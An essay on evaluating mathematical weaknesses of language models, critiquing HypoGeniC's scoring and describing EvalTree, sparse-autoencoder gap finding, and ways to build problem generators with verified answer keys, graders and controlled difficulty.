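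The scores within each pair also differ by only 0.0001 to 0.006. The score for modular arithmetic, printed as 0.8226950354609929, equals 116/141, so HypoGeniC probably tried this hypothesis on 141 examples. One more wrong prediction would have put its score below the one for spatial reasoning.

In the appendix, hypotheses with nearly the same wording get different scores. One about "the combination of Prealgebra and Algebra" scored 0.81, and one about "a combination of Prealgebra and Algebra" scored 0.64. Two hypotheses about multi-step reasoning that differ only in a capital letter scored 0.79 and 0.82. With this much noise, a gap of 0.006 is too small to show which hypothesis is better, so the five matching pairs are most likely due to luck.

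Fu and colleagues write that they took the two hypotheses with the highest scores from each list. But they did not use the top-scoring hypothesis on the low granularity list, multi-step reasoning combined with sequences, which scored 0.826.

The conclusions about granularity are no better supported. Fu and colleagues report that solve rates fell from the extremely low to the low granularity list and then rose as the lists became finer. But the averages for the four lists, from coarse to fine, are 80%, 52.5%, 92.5% and 75%, so the solve rate fell again at the finest list. Fu and colleagues also say the baseline list's problems were easy, with an average solve rate of 92.5%, because its categories overlap. But the mid granularity list has the same average and far less overlap. Each average covers only two topics, and the topics differ from list to list, so the choice of topic could explain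 all of these differences.

### What the scores reward

The score is supposed to show how well a hypothesis predicts Llama's errors, so HypoGeniC needs both problems that Llama solved and problems it failed. Fu and colleagues write that they ran it on the failed problems, but their prompts mention both correct and wrong answers, so it isn't clear which data they used.

If hypotheses were scored only on failed problems, vague ones would score higher. Suppose that 15 of 100 failed problems involve modular arithmetic. The hypothesis that Llama fails at modular arithmetic, applied strictly, predicts only those 15 failures and scores 0.15. The hypothesis that Llama fails at all mathematics predicts all 100 and scores 1.00, though it is useless.

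If Fu and colleagues included solved problems, the score depends on the share of problems that were solved. If that share were 77%, a model that ignores the hypothesis and always predicts that the answer will be correct would score 0.77, and 0.82 would be only a slight improvement. They don't report the share, so there is no baseline to compare the scores with.

Another fault in the prompt that produces the scores is that it includes Llama's answer along with the problem. GPT-4.1-mini has to judge whether the answer is correct in view of the hypothesis, but it can ignore the hypothesis and check the answer itself. This would explain why hypotheses about modular arithmetic, spatial reasoning and linear equations all scored about 0.82, although few MATH problems involve all three. The score would then mostly measure how well GPT-4.1-mini grades answers.

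For a better score, the researcher should give the scoring model only the problem and have it label whether solving the problem requires the named topic. The researcher can then compare Llama's solve rate on problems that require the topic with its rate on the rest. None of these problems should have been used to propose the hypothesis.

### Reading the generated problems

The appendix prints 20 generated problems, the size of a test set, for one hypothesis from each list. Fu and colleagues call these problems samples but don't say whether they are the sets Llama attempted. If they are, several of the solve rates need a different explanation.

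The list for function evaluation and composition contains no functions to evaluate or compose. It consists mainly of linear equations, systems of equations and stories about bakeries, car rentals and pocket money. One problem gives the equations x + 2y − 3z = 5 and 2x − y + z = 3 and asks for x when y = 2 and z = 1. The first equation gives x = 4 and the second gives x = 2. The solve rate for this hypothesis was 90%, but if these were the problems used, that rate does not measure how well the model composes functions.

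The high granularity list for function evaluation does contain functions, but five of its formulas have ambiguous fractions. One problem is to evaluate "g/g-9+11/g" at 6. By the usual order of operations, g/g is 1 and the answer is 1 − 9 + 11/6, or about −6.17. But the writer may have meant g/(g−9), since another problem in the list has a formula of the same shape with brackets, and then the answer is about −0.17. Llama failed 9 of the 20 problems. If it interpreted the five ambiguous formulas differently from the models that supplied the answer key, five of those nine failures came from the notation.

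In the modular arithmetic list, one problem is to find an x such that 9x leaves remainder 30 on division by 99. No such x exists, because 9x and 99 are both multiples of 9 but 30 is not. Another problem is to count the six-digit numbers whose digit sum is a multiple of 7. Almost all the work is careful counting, and a model could get it wrong while finding every remainder correctly.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge this last difficulty. They write that a model may fail a problem labelled "modular arithmetic" because of its wording, the length of its solution or some auxiliary skill, and that their hypotheses show associations, not causes. The 45% therefore can't show what makes these problems hard for Llama. Finding that out would take matched sets like the four in the previous section.

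The other lists also have flaws. The list for geometry with algebra describes two perpendicular lines as parallel, has 25 sectors of 72 degrees cut from a single disc (which has room for five), and includes a question that refers to "Problem 7". The baseline list contains only about 11 different problems. It has three versions of one question about flour for a bakery and two about a water tank, and most of its problems are very easy despite the request for challenging ones. Some problems also break off at a percent sign, probably because of a typesetting error.

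Either these lists had already been filtered and the filter missed a lot, or they hadn't and readers can't see the problems behind the ten solve rates. A study like this should publish the exact problems, the answer key and the model's answers. Anyone who repeats the method should read every problem in the final sets, which takes an afternoon at 20 problems per set.

### Sorting a benchmark into skills with EvalTree

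A simpler way to mine failures is to sort every problem in a benchmark by skill, including those the model solved. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a tree of skills that runs from broad to narrow.

A language model first describes the skill that each problem requires, leaving out the problem's specific content. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm uses these numbers to split the problems into groups, and keeps splitting the groups until each holds a single problem. A language model then names each group by summarising the smaller groups within it.

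EvalTree then searches the tree from the top for groups in which the solve rate is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the target model solves 17 of the 40 problems in a group. A model with a true solve rate of 60% would solve 17 or fewer only about 2% of the time, so the group counts as weak. EvalTree reports a group only if every sufficiently large subgroup is weak too. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at the four basic operations, this rule prevents EvalTree from reporting a weakness in algebra as a whole.

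On MATH, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. These figures are easier to interpret than HypoGeniC's scores because solve rates can be compared directly. They still need some caution, because EvalTree tests many groups separately for significance and doesn't formally correct for the number of tests. If a tree has 200 groups and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten groups could look weak by chance. Zeng and colleagues leave users to allow for this when choosing the threshold.

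EvalTree includes checks that Fu and colleagues did not run. One used invented test results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses, and EvalTree recovered those weaknesses better than two earlier methods at most settings. Another looked at real models' scores on problems that matched their reported weaknesses but had been held back from the analysis. The models generally scored below the threshold on those problems as well.

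In another experiment, a language model wrote training problems for Llama 3.1 8B. Some targeted the weaknesses EvalTree had found, and an equal number were based on a general description of MATH. The targeted problems raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as the general ones. Because there were equally many of each, extra training material alone can't explain the larger gain.

A weak group can still have a cause outside the model. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In a group of requests about ethical and inclusive communication, much smaller models such as Alpaca 13B ranked above GPT-4. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Zeng and colleagues discovered this by looking at the requests, since the statistics did not show it.

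The descriptions can also be too vague to use. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, ran EvalTree on MATH for five small models. At the strictest setting, the first weakness listed for Qwen3-4B was a long phrase about applying "advanced mathematical techniques" to functions, patterns, sequences and series, from which it would be difficult to write a generator. The first weakness listed for Llama 3.1 8B was exactly the same phrase, which suggests that the group it describes contains problems that are hard for many models.

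### Finding gaps with a model's internal features

Bohacek and colleagues developed their own method, Competency Gaps, which sorts problems by a model's internal activity as it processes them. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's internal state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature tends to become active for one kind of content, and a language model labels it based on the texts that activate it. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has more than 45,000 features, one of which is labeled "Mathematical addition operator in calculations".

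For each feature, the method computes the model's average result on a benchmark, weighted by how active the feature is in each problem:

score = Σ(result × activity) / Σ(activity)

Suppose a feature has activity 0.8 in a problem that the model fails, 0.2 in a problem that it solves, and 0 everywhere else. Its score is 0.2/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the model does badly where the feature is active. The method then averages the scores over all the benchmarks in which the feature appears. A feature counts as a gap if this average is practically zero.

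With Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks, the lowest-scoring features included those for the addition operator, dates, cooking times and palindromes. Bohacek and colleagues take the match with known weaknesses, such as reasoning about letters, as support for the method. The scores were also stable, typically varying by only 0.014 when they repeated the analysis 100 times and left out a random fifth of the problems each time.

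However, a stable score can still be misleading. A feature that is active mainly in difficult problems gets a low score whatever the model's skill with the content it represents. Bohacek and colleagues call this the "hard-question confound" and leave it for future work. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the lowest-scoring features included "multi-digit numbers" and "boxed numerical answers in a mathematical context". The first might reflect a real weakness in arithmetic, but the second probably doesn't represent a skill and may be active mostly in a benchmark that the model finds hard.

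The number of features is also a practical difficulty. The method found more than 8,000 gaps for Llama 3.1 8B, and Bohacek and colleagues used another language model to filter and summarise them. The features' labels need checking too. One of the worst features for Llama had a label about adjusting image contrast, although the model can't process images; the feature had responded to image metadata and editing tutorials. The method also needs access to a model's internal state, so it doesn't work directly on models available only through a company's service. An autoencoder built for a different model can stand in, and in one comparison it led to broadly similar themes, though not the same individual features.

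Difficulty also confounds EvalTree's results, since a group of problems can have a low solve rate because its problems take more steps. A quick first check is to give the weak group to a second model with a similar overall score. If the second model does just as badly, the problems are probably hard in general. If it does much better, the target model may have a weakness of its own, and it is worth generating matched problems to find out what it is.

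## Writing a problem generator and checking its answers

A researcher can produce matched problems in three ways. A program can build each problem and compute the answer, a formal grammar can produce the mathematics for a language model to put into words, or a language model can write the problems freely. The methods differ in cost, the variety of problems they produce, and how faulty problems arise.

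### Programs that compute their own answers

Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, wrote dozens of small generators covering British school mathematics up to age 16, each producing two million training questions. They found that picking numbers at random works badly, because a product of random fractions is zero if any of them is zero, and two random linear equations rarely have whole-number solutions. So for most topics they picked the answer first and worked backwards to the question.

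One of their problems is to find r, given −42r + 27c = −1167 and 130r + 4c = 372. A generator can ensure that this problem has a solution by starting from r = 4 and c = −37, choosing the four coefficients, and calculating the two right-hand sides.

Working backwards also lets a researcher give different problem sets the same range of answers. Saxton and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. It scored 90% or more both on sums with several terms and on chains of multiplication and division, but only about 50% on problems that mixed all four operations with brackets. The answers had the same distribution in all three sets, so the size of the answers can't explain the drop.

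Once the code is written, generating more problems takes almost no work, but every new topic needs its own code. The problems also vary little in wording, and a small change in the text can change a model's answer. The trained Transformer correctly answered 68 to "Calculate 17 * 4." but 69 without the full stop. Identical wording is useful for comparing two sets of problems, but a result from a single template may depend on that template.

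*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 101 language models and 44 kinds of task. Each of its generators takes settings, such as the length of a list, and a *seed*, a number that determines all the random choices. A solver then looks for every solution. The program skips problems that have none, and the grader accepts any solution if there are several.

Faults in such programs tend to be systematic, because one wrong line of code affects every problem of a given type. The number of different problems a program can make is also easy to overestimate. The main text of *BeyondBench* claims more than 10¹⁸ versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, while a table in the appendix gives 48. If the table is right, a run of 1,000 problems consists mostly of repeats. Using more seeds doesn't help, since many seeds can lead to the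 same problem.

### A grammar for the mathematics, a language model for the words

Word problems need more varied language than templates provide, so *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) separates constructing a problem from wording it. It covers 44 standards from the Common Core, a school curriculum that 41 American states use. Each standard has its own grammar, a set of rules for assembling a problem in symbols. One first-grade standard covers addition and subtraction within 20, so the generator discards any problem in which an intermediate result exceeds 20. It also deletes statements that don't affect the answer. SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, solves most of the problems.

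GPT-4 then turned the symbols into English, guided by two hand-written examples for each standard and, for stories, a random theme such as "Pirate ship". Because GPT-4 could change the mathematics as it wrote, it also translated its English back into symbols without seeing the original ones. The solver solved this new version, and the program discarded the problem if the answer differed from the original answer.

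Mishra and colleagues reviewed 245 problems by hand to see how well this works. In 30 of them (12.2%), the English did not match the symbols. The check removed 25 of the 30, along with 7 good problems. That left 213 problems, and 208 of them (97.7%) were sound. (The paper gives 210 out of 215, which is the same percentage but doesn't fit its other numbers.) The full set of 9,607 problems, including follow-up questions, cost about $330 in 2024, or 3.4 cents each.

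An error rate of 2.3% is small for a benchmark, but if the target model solves 97% of the problems, most of its apparent failures could be faults in the questions. The check compares only answers, so it passes a wrong story that happens to give the right number. GPT-4 also both writes and reads the problems, so it might misread a sentence in the same way it miswrote it. And because the check discards good problems that GPT-4 misreads, the remaining ones are somewhat easier for GPT-4 to understand, and perhaps for related models too.

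GPT-4o came first among the models tested, so Mishra and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write and check a smaller set of problems. GPT-4o still beat Claude 3 Opus on this set, 95.4% to 90.9%, so its lead probably did not come from familiar wording.

The method covers only problems that a solver can answer. The 44 standards are about a fifth of the 229 from kindergarten to eighth grade, and none of them requires explanations or drawings.

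### Language models that write freely

A language model can write a problem on any topic without new code, as Llama did for Fu and colleagues. This takes little effort, but the problems may not make sense, and their answers have to be worked out separately. The problems can also lack variety, as with the repeated bakery and water-tank questions.

The faults are hard to deal with because they depend on the topic. A model writes worse problems about mathematics it doesn't understand, so the set meant to reveal the weakness contains more faults than the control set. This can produce a gap in solve rates even if the target model has no weakness.

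A compromise is to have the language model write the generator instead of the problems. In *ReSyn* (2026), a model writes code that both creates problems and checks proposed answers. A person can read one program more easily than several hundred problems, although a program with a subtle mistake will repeat it every time. For a suspected weakness in arithmetic or algebra, a short program is usually the best choice, whoever writes it. The grammar method is worth the extra effort when the suspected weakness involves stories, and free writing is mainly useful for exploring before forming a precise hypothesis.

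### A generator for remainders of powers

Fu and colleagues' list for modular arithmetic includes finding the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 25, the *modulus*. Raising the exponent to a million would not make this problem harder, even though the exponent seems the obvious way to set the difficulty and 7¹⁰⁰ already has 85 digits. This is because 7² is 49, which is one less than 50, so it behaves like −1 modulo 25. Since 7¹⁰⁰ is (7²)⁵⁰, its remainder is that of (−1)⁵⁰, which is 1.

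When divided by 25, the powers of 7 leave remainders 7, 24, 18 and 1, which then repeat in that order. This cycle has length 4, and 100 is a multiple of 4, so the answer is the last remainder in the cycle, 1.

*Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) prints two attempts at 7¹⁰⁰ mod 13 by successive versions of an AI agent. The earlier version multiplied by 7 repeatedly, went wrong around the fortieth step and answered 4. The later version used the fact that the powers of 7 mod 13 repeat every 12 steps. Since 100 = 8 × 12 + 4, the answer is 7⁴ mod 13, which is 9.

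The table shows how many multiplications different methods take to solve four problems. Repeated squaring means calculating 7², 7⁴, 7⁸ and so on, each by squaring the one before, and then multiplying the ones that are needed. For example, 7¹⁰⁰ is 7⁶⁴ × 7³² × 7⁴.

| Problem | Answer | Cycle length | One at a time | Finding the cycle | Repeated squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7¹⁰⁰ mod 25 | 1 | 4 | 99 | 3 | 8 |
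| 7¹⁰⁰ mod 13 | 9 | 12 | 99 | 11 | 8 |
| 2⁹⁹ mod 25 | 13 | 20 | 98 | 19 | 9 |
| 2²⁷ mod 29 | 15 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 7 |

The exponent determines how much work a problem takes only if the model multiplies one step at a time. The last problem has the smallest exponent but is the hardest for a model that looks for a cycle. All four are about equally hard for a model that squares repeatedly. It therefore helps to record the exponent and cycle length for every problem, and to read some of the model's written steps to see which method it uses.

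A model that writes problems freely won't necessarily avoid ones that only look hard. Fu and colleagues' list has four powers with exponents of 100 or more, but their cycles have lengths 4, 4, 4 and 8, so each can be solved in a few lines.

The generator should calculate the cycle length rather than take it from a theorem. Euler's theorem guarantees that 3⁴⁰⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 1000. In an example from *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), a model concludes from this that the cycle length is 400. The correct length is 100, because 3¹⁰⁰ already leaves remainder 1. A generator that made the same mistake would label its problems with the wrong difficulty.

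The following pseudocode makes a set of problems with a chosen modulus m and cycle length L. "gcd" stands for the greatest common divisor.

```
function cycle_length(a, m):
    x = a mod m
    length = 1
    while x ≠ 1:
        x = (x × a) mod m
        length = length + 1
    return length

function fast_remainder(a, n, m):          # repeated squaring
    result = 1
    square = a mod m
    while n > 0:
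        if n is odd:
            result = (result × square) mod m
        square = (square × square) mod m
        n = n div 2                        # halve, rounding down
    return result

function make_problems(m, L, count, seed):
    rng = new random source started with seed
    bases = every a from 2 to m − 1 with gcd(a, m) = 1
            and cycle_length(a, m) = L
    if bases is empty: stop with an error
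    seen = empty set
    problems = empty list
    tries = 0
    while problems has fewer than count entries:
        tries = tries + 1
        if tries > 1000 × count: stop with an error
        a = rng picks one of bases
        r = rng picks a whole number from 0 to L − 1
        n = rng picks an exponent from 100 to 999 with n mod L = r
        if (a, n, m) is in seen: go to the next try
        answer = fast_remainder(a, n, m)
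        if answer ≠ (a^n, written out in full) mod m:
            stop with an error
        text = "What remainder does {a}^{n} leave on division
                by {m}? Give a whole number from 0 to {m − 1}."
        add (a, n, m) to seen
        add (text, answer, a, n, m, L, r) to problems
    return problems
```

The condition gcd(a, m) = 1 means that the base and the modulus have no common factor greater than 1. If they share one, the remainders may never return to 1. For example, when the modulus is 25, the powers of 10 leave remainders 10, 0, 0, 0 and so on, so the first function would run forever.

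The program picks r, the position in the cycle, before it picks the exponent, which makes every position equally likely. This is Saxton and colleagues' method of starting from the answer. All exponents have three digits, so a model that splits numbers into groups of three digits should read each exponent as a single token.

With m = 25 and L = 4, the program uses the bases 7 and 18. With L = 20, it uses 2, 3, 8, 12, 13, 17, 22 and 23. A researcher who suspects that long cycles cause errors can compare problems from these two sets, which share a modulus and a range of exponents. The bases also differ, so the comparison doesn't yet fully isolate cycle length.

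### Lucky guesses

A remainder on division by m is one of m numbers, from 0 to m − 1. A model that picks one of them at random is right with probability 1/m, or 33% of the time when m is 3 and about 1% when m is 97. Suppose a model really solves 40% of the problems and guesses the rest. Its expected solve rate is 0.40 + 0.60/3 = 60% with modulus 3 and 0.40 + 0.60/97 = 40.6% with modulus 97. The model seems much better with small moduli, although its skill is the same. If p is the observed solve rate, then

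(p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

estimates the share that the model really solved.

This correction assumes that the guesses are spread evenly, but they may not be. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained small networks to find remainders of powers. For unusual problems whose right answer was 91, one network's most common answer was 1, and the researchers suspect that the network used 1 as a fallback.

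A model that falls back on 1 as an answer would distort the comparison between the two sets with modulus 25. Each cycle contains 1 exactly once, so a model that always answers 1 scores 25% when the cycle length is 4 and 5% when it is 20. It would appear to have trouble with long cycles even though it did no arithmetic. The answer is 1 whenever r is 0, so the program stores r to let the researcher score those problems separately.

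Multiple-choice questions keep the chance of a correct guess constant but high. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) turns MathCAMPS into sets of 100 four-option questions per grade, so a random guess is right 25% of the time in every grade. When the answer is a computed number, an open-ended question is nearly always better.

### Choosing the numbers

Problem generators usually make every value in a range equally likely, but this often gives an uneven test. About 90% of the whole numbers from 0 to a million have six digits, so a set chosen this way contains hardly any short numbers. Africa and colleagues also tried making each length about equally common, which is usually better.

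The answers can also be unevenly distributed. When Africa and colleagues chose the modulus uniformly from 1 to 100, small remainders were much more common than large ones, because a remainder of 90 requires a modulus above 90, while a remainder of 1 is possible with any modulus from 2 up. Generating a separate set of problems for each modulus avoids this.

Separate sets also show differences that an average would hide. During training, the network's accuracy on the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92, all multiples of 23, jumped from 20% to 100% at the same time. Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 explicit remainder problems, with numbers from 1 to 200 and moduli from 2 to 100. That is enough to estimate an overall solve rate, but it gives only about ten problems per modulus.

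### Removing duplicates

Drawing numbers from a narrow range quickly produces duplicate problems. For their comparison with calendar questions, Feucht and colleagues limited the sum of the two numbers to three times the modulus. With modulus 7, only 210 different problems fit that limit, so a sample of 1,000 would repeat some of them.

Duplicate problems can create a false pattern. Africa and colleagues collected 10,012 problems whose correct answer was 91 and found that their network answered 19 to every one, which looked like a strange but consistent rule. But only 512 of the problems were distinct. After they removed the duplicates and drew a larger sample, the network's most common answer was 1, and 19 appeared only for frequent inputs.

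The pseudocode finds duplicates by comparing the numbers a, n and m rather than the text, because the same problem can be worded in different ways. Saxton and colleagues limited duplicates by choosing numbers from ranges so large that any given test question had at most a 1 in 10⁸ chance of appearing in a single draw. With two million training questions, at most about 2% of the test questions should also appear in the training data.

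Different problems can reduce to nearly the same calculation. With modulus 25 and cycle length 4, the program can write 1,800 different questions. For a model that reduces the exponent, these come down to eight cases, since there are two bases and four positions in each cycle. If the model gets one case wrong, it will probably repeat the error in hundreds of questions. Using more moduli adds cases. For example, 12 has a cycle of length 4 modulo 29, and so does 6 modulo 37.

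### Does each problem have exactly one answer?

Questions about the remainder of a power always have exactly one answer, but many other questions don't. Llama's problem, 9x ≡ 30 (mod 99), has no solution because 9 divides 99 but not 30, so no multiple of 9 leaves remainder 30 when divided by 99.

The congruence ax ≡ b (mod m) has a solution only if the greatest common divisor of a and m divides b. For a = 9 and m = 99, this divisor is 9, so only one in nine values of b works. A generator that chose b at random would usually produce a problem with no solution, so it should choose x first and calculate b from it.

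This guarantees at least one solution, but there may be more. If the 30 becomes 27, then x = 3 works, and so do 14, 25, 36, 47, 58, 69, 80 and 91. The number of solutions from 0 to m − 1 equals the greatest common divisor, which is 9 here. If the answer key contained only 3, a model that answered 14 would be marked wrong.

One way to deal with this is to list all the solutions and accept any of them, as Srivastava and colleagues do. That is fair, but it makes guessing easier, since a random number from 0 to 98 is now right one time in 11 instead of one in 99. The other way is to ask for the smallest positive solution, which has one answer but adds a condition that the model may fail to apply. Either is acceptable if the test and control sets use the same rule.

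### Confirming the answer key

A generator should calculate each answer by two different methods, because running the same function twice would repeat its mistakes. The pseudocode uses repeated squaring and then checks the result by computing aⁿ in full, which is slow but leaves little room for error. Ideally, a second person writes the checking code from the English question alone, because a misunderstanding of the question can otherwise affect both methods.

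It also helps to give a few dozen problems to a strong model with a calculator and look at every answer that differs from the generator's. Some differences will be the model's errors, but others will come from ambiguous questions. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the model and the programmer may have made the same assumption.

### Grading equivalent answers

A grader can mark correct answers wrong even with a perfect answer key. *Enhancing Neural Mathematical Reasoning by Abductive Combination with Symbolic Library* (2022) points out that many forms of an answer can have the same meaning. Saxton and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the key character for character, so if the key contained 2\*f\*\*3, a model that wrote 2f³ would fail. This did little harm to networks trained on that notation, but a general language model won't necessarily use it.

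For algebra, the grader can use a program such as SymPy to subtract the model's expression from the answer key and check whether the result simplifies to zero. For numbers, the researcher has to decide in advance what counts as equal. In the remainder problem, 24 and −1 are equivalent modulo 25, but only 24 is a remainder in the usual sense, so the question requires a number from 0 to 24. The researcher also needs a rule for rounding. GPT-4o came first on MathCAMPS overall but 22nd on pairs of linear equations, because it tended to replace fractions with decimal approximations. Whether to count this as a weakness in algebra or a formatting habit depends on what the researcher wants to measure.

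The grader also has to find the answer in the response. If a model writes "7^100 ≡ 1 (mod 25)", a program that takes the last number will read 25 as the answer. Mishra and colleagues used simple rules first, then had another language model, Llama 3 70B, reread every response that the rules had marked wrong. This recovered many correct answers in unexpected formats, but it can only raise scores, because the responses marked right are not reread. In their example, a model writes "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls" when the correct answer is 2, and the rules pick out the 2 and mark the response right. They found only a handful of such cases, but rereading a sample of the responses marked right and of those marked wrong easily avoids the bias.

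A strange pattern in the scores may come from the grader. *BeyondBench* reports how often each model followed the required answer format. On the easy tasks this rate ranges from 47% to 100%, but on the medium-difficulty tasks it is exactly 92.00% for most of the models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5. Such different models are unlikely to make format errors at exactly the same rate, so the prompts or the format checker probably caused the pattern. Before the main run, a researcher should test the grader on a few dozen made-up responses, both right and wrong, in as many formats as possible.

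### Seeds and publication

Other researchers need to be able to regenerate a problem set, which they can usually do by running the same code with the same settings and seed. But a new version of a programming language can change how it makes random choices, so the original researcher should also save the problems themselves.

But a public seed also lets model developers regenerate the problems and train on them, deliberately or not. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, published their code and used the seed 42 for all their experiments. It is better to publish the code and keep the seed private until the set is no longer in use. Meanwhile, other researchers can generate new problems with their own seeds, and if the finding is real, models should solve those at similar rates.

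Researchers can publish a cryptographic hash of the problem file before the test to prove later that they didn't change the problems after seeing the results. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and any change to the file gives a different hash. The seed should then be a long random number, because anyone could find a seed like 42 by running the generator with every small number until the hash matched.

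A full release would contain:

- the generator, with its settings and the version of every program it uses
- the exact prompts, including any instructions about steps or tools
- the grader and the invented responses used to test it
- the hash at the time of the test, and the seed, problems and model responses later.

The model responses have to wait because they usually repeat the questions.

A private seed keeps the test problems secret, but if the generator is published, a model may still have trained on problems of the same type. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released more than 100 generators with adjustable difficulty, mainly as training material. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on some of the tasks in a category and tested it on another task from the same category. Its score rose by 11.7 percentage points in algebra and by 6.3 points in arithmetic,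 where it reached 96.0%. *TRON* (2026) lists several more collections of this kind and adds 520 generators for problems with images.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't contamination, because a model that learns a general method from similar problems has really learned it. That is reasonable if the researcher only wants to know whether the model can find remainders of powers, but less convincing if the remainders are meant as a sign of some broader ability, since practice on one type of problem can raise the score without improving that ability. In that case, it may be worth also keeping the generator private until the study is finished, and sharing it only with reviewers.

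To test a model that runs on a company's servers, a researcher has to send the company every question, so the questions can't stay secret. The answer key stays private, but the company's models could probably work out most of the answers, so it is safest to use a new seed for each round of testing.

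## Raising difficulty one factor at a time

The simplest way to make arithmetic problems harder is to make the expressions longer, but longer expressions usually also take more steps, have deeper brackets and produce larger intermediate numbers. A falling solve rate therefore doesn't show which of these factors caused the errors.

| Expression | Answer | Operations | Levels of brackets | Largest number |
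|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 − 9 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 − 9 − 7 − 4 − 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 − (9 − (7 − (4 − 2))) | 26 | 4 | 3 | 30 |
| 30 × 9 × 7 × 4 × 2 | 15120 | 4 | 0 | 15120 |
| 30 × (9 + 7 × (4 + 2)) | 1530 | 4 | 2 | 1530 |

If a model solves the first expression but not the last, any of the last three columns could explain it, and so could the mix of operations. The second and third expressions are a better pair. They have the same numbers in the same order and the same four subtractions, so only the brackets differ. (With additions this pair would be useless, because a model could ignore the brackets and still be right.)

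Two expressions nested to the same depth can still differ in difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models remained weaker on expressions that branch to the right, such as a × (b + (c − d)), than on others of the same depth.

### Building chains of functions

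Function composition, in which the output of one function becomes the input of the next, is a convenient way to vary the number of dependent steps. Suppose t(s) = s/(s − 6), and the problem is to find t(t(t(2))). The innermost function comes first:

- t(2) = 2/(2 − 6) = −1/2
- t(−1/2) = (−1/2)/(−13/2) = 1/13
- t(1/13) = (1/13)/(−77/13) = −1/77

The answer is −1/77. Two more applications give 1/463 and −1/2777, so the denominator grows about sixfold each time. A model that fails at depth five might handle composition correctly but make a mistake with the fractions.

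This function has other drawbacks. Since 1/t(s) = 1 − 6/s, a model can avoid almost all the fractions by working with the reciprocals, which are −2, 13 and −77. If the chain starts at 7, every value is 7, and if it starts at 6, the first step divides by zero.

To vary only the depth, the generator has to keep the numbers about the same size. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) does this with functions on a fixed set of whole numbers from 0 to N − 1, so no value can ever leave the set. With ordinary arithmetic, the generator can discard any chain that leaves a chosen range. For example, take a(x) = x + 17, b(x) = 109 − x and c(x) = 2x, and keep only chains in which every value has two digits:

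| Depth | Problem | Values along the way | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c(40) | none | 80 |
| 2 | b(c(40)) | 80 | 29 |
| 3 | a(b(c(40))) | 80, 29 | 46 |
| 4 | c(a(b(c(40)))) | 80, 29, 46 | 92 |

Each function should also affect the answer. Applying b twice in a row returns the original input, so a chain with two adjacent b's is two steps shorter than it looks. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) applies both rules to chains of text operations, keeping a chain only if every intermediate text has at most 96 characters and every function changes the final answer.

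One-to-one functions are best because they never map two different inputs to the same output. Some of the functions in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* deliberately map many inputs to a few outputs. With such functions, a wrong value early in the chain can still lead to the right answer by luck, and this becomes more likely as the chain gets longer.

It also helps to choose functions whose order matters. In an example from *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), doubling 699 and then adding 10 gives 1408, while adding 10 first gives 1418. An answer of 1418 therefore suggests that the model applied the functions in the wrong order rather than miscalculated.

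Each prompt in a good control set for depth four would contain four separate calculations, such as c(40), b(63), a(29) and c(35), and require all four answers. The amount of arithmetic and the size of the numbers match those in the chain, but the model never has to use its own results. The inputs should come from different chains, because a prompt containing c(40) and then b(80) would reveal the first answer.

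### How low a score counts as failure

A model that makes mistakes on single steps will make more of them on chains, even if it has no trouble composing. The probability that it gets two steps right is

P(first right) × P(second right, given that the first is right).

If the steps fail independently, the second factor is the model's ordinary accuracy on the second step. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) gives the example of two questions with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, for which the expected accuracy on both is their product, 0.56. A score of 56% on the pair is lower than either single score, but only a score below 56% would be evidence of a weakness in composing the steps.

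If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it should solve a chain of d steps with probability pᵈ. A model that gets 95% of single steps right should therefore solve about 60% of ten-step chains.

The product can be too low a benchmark when some chains are easier than others. Suppose a model always gets the steps in half the chains right, and gets each step in the other half right 80% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is 90%, which predicts 0.9¹⁰ = 35% for ten steps. But the model should solve all of the first half and 11% of the second, or 55% overall. A score of 45% would beat the 35% prediction, so a real weakness would be missed. Multiplying the rates for the steps within each chain before averaging over the chains avoids this error.

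*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long sequences of requests to software services, found a large difference in this direction. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single steps on average, which predicts that it would complete 35% of 20-step sequences, but it completed 72.7%. The benchmark already allowed for differences between its simulated environments, so the remaining gap probably arose because a model that handled the early steps tended to handle the later ones too, and because the grader did not recheck every step.

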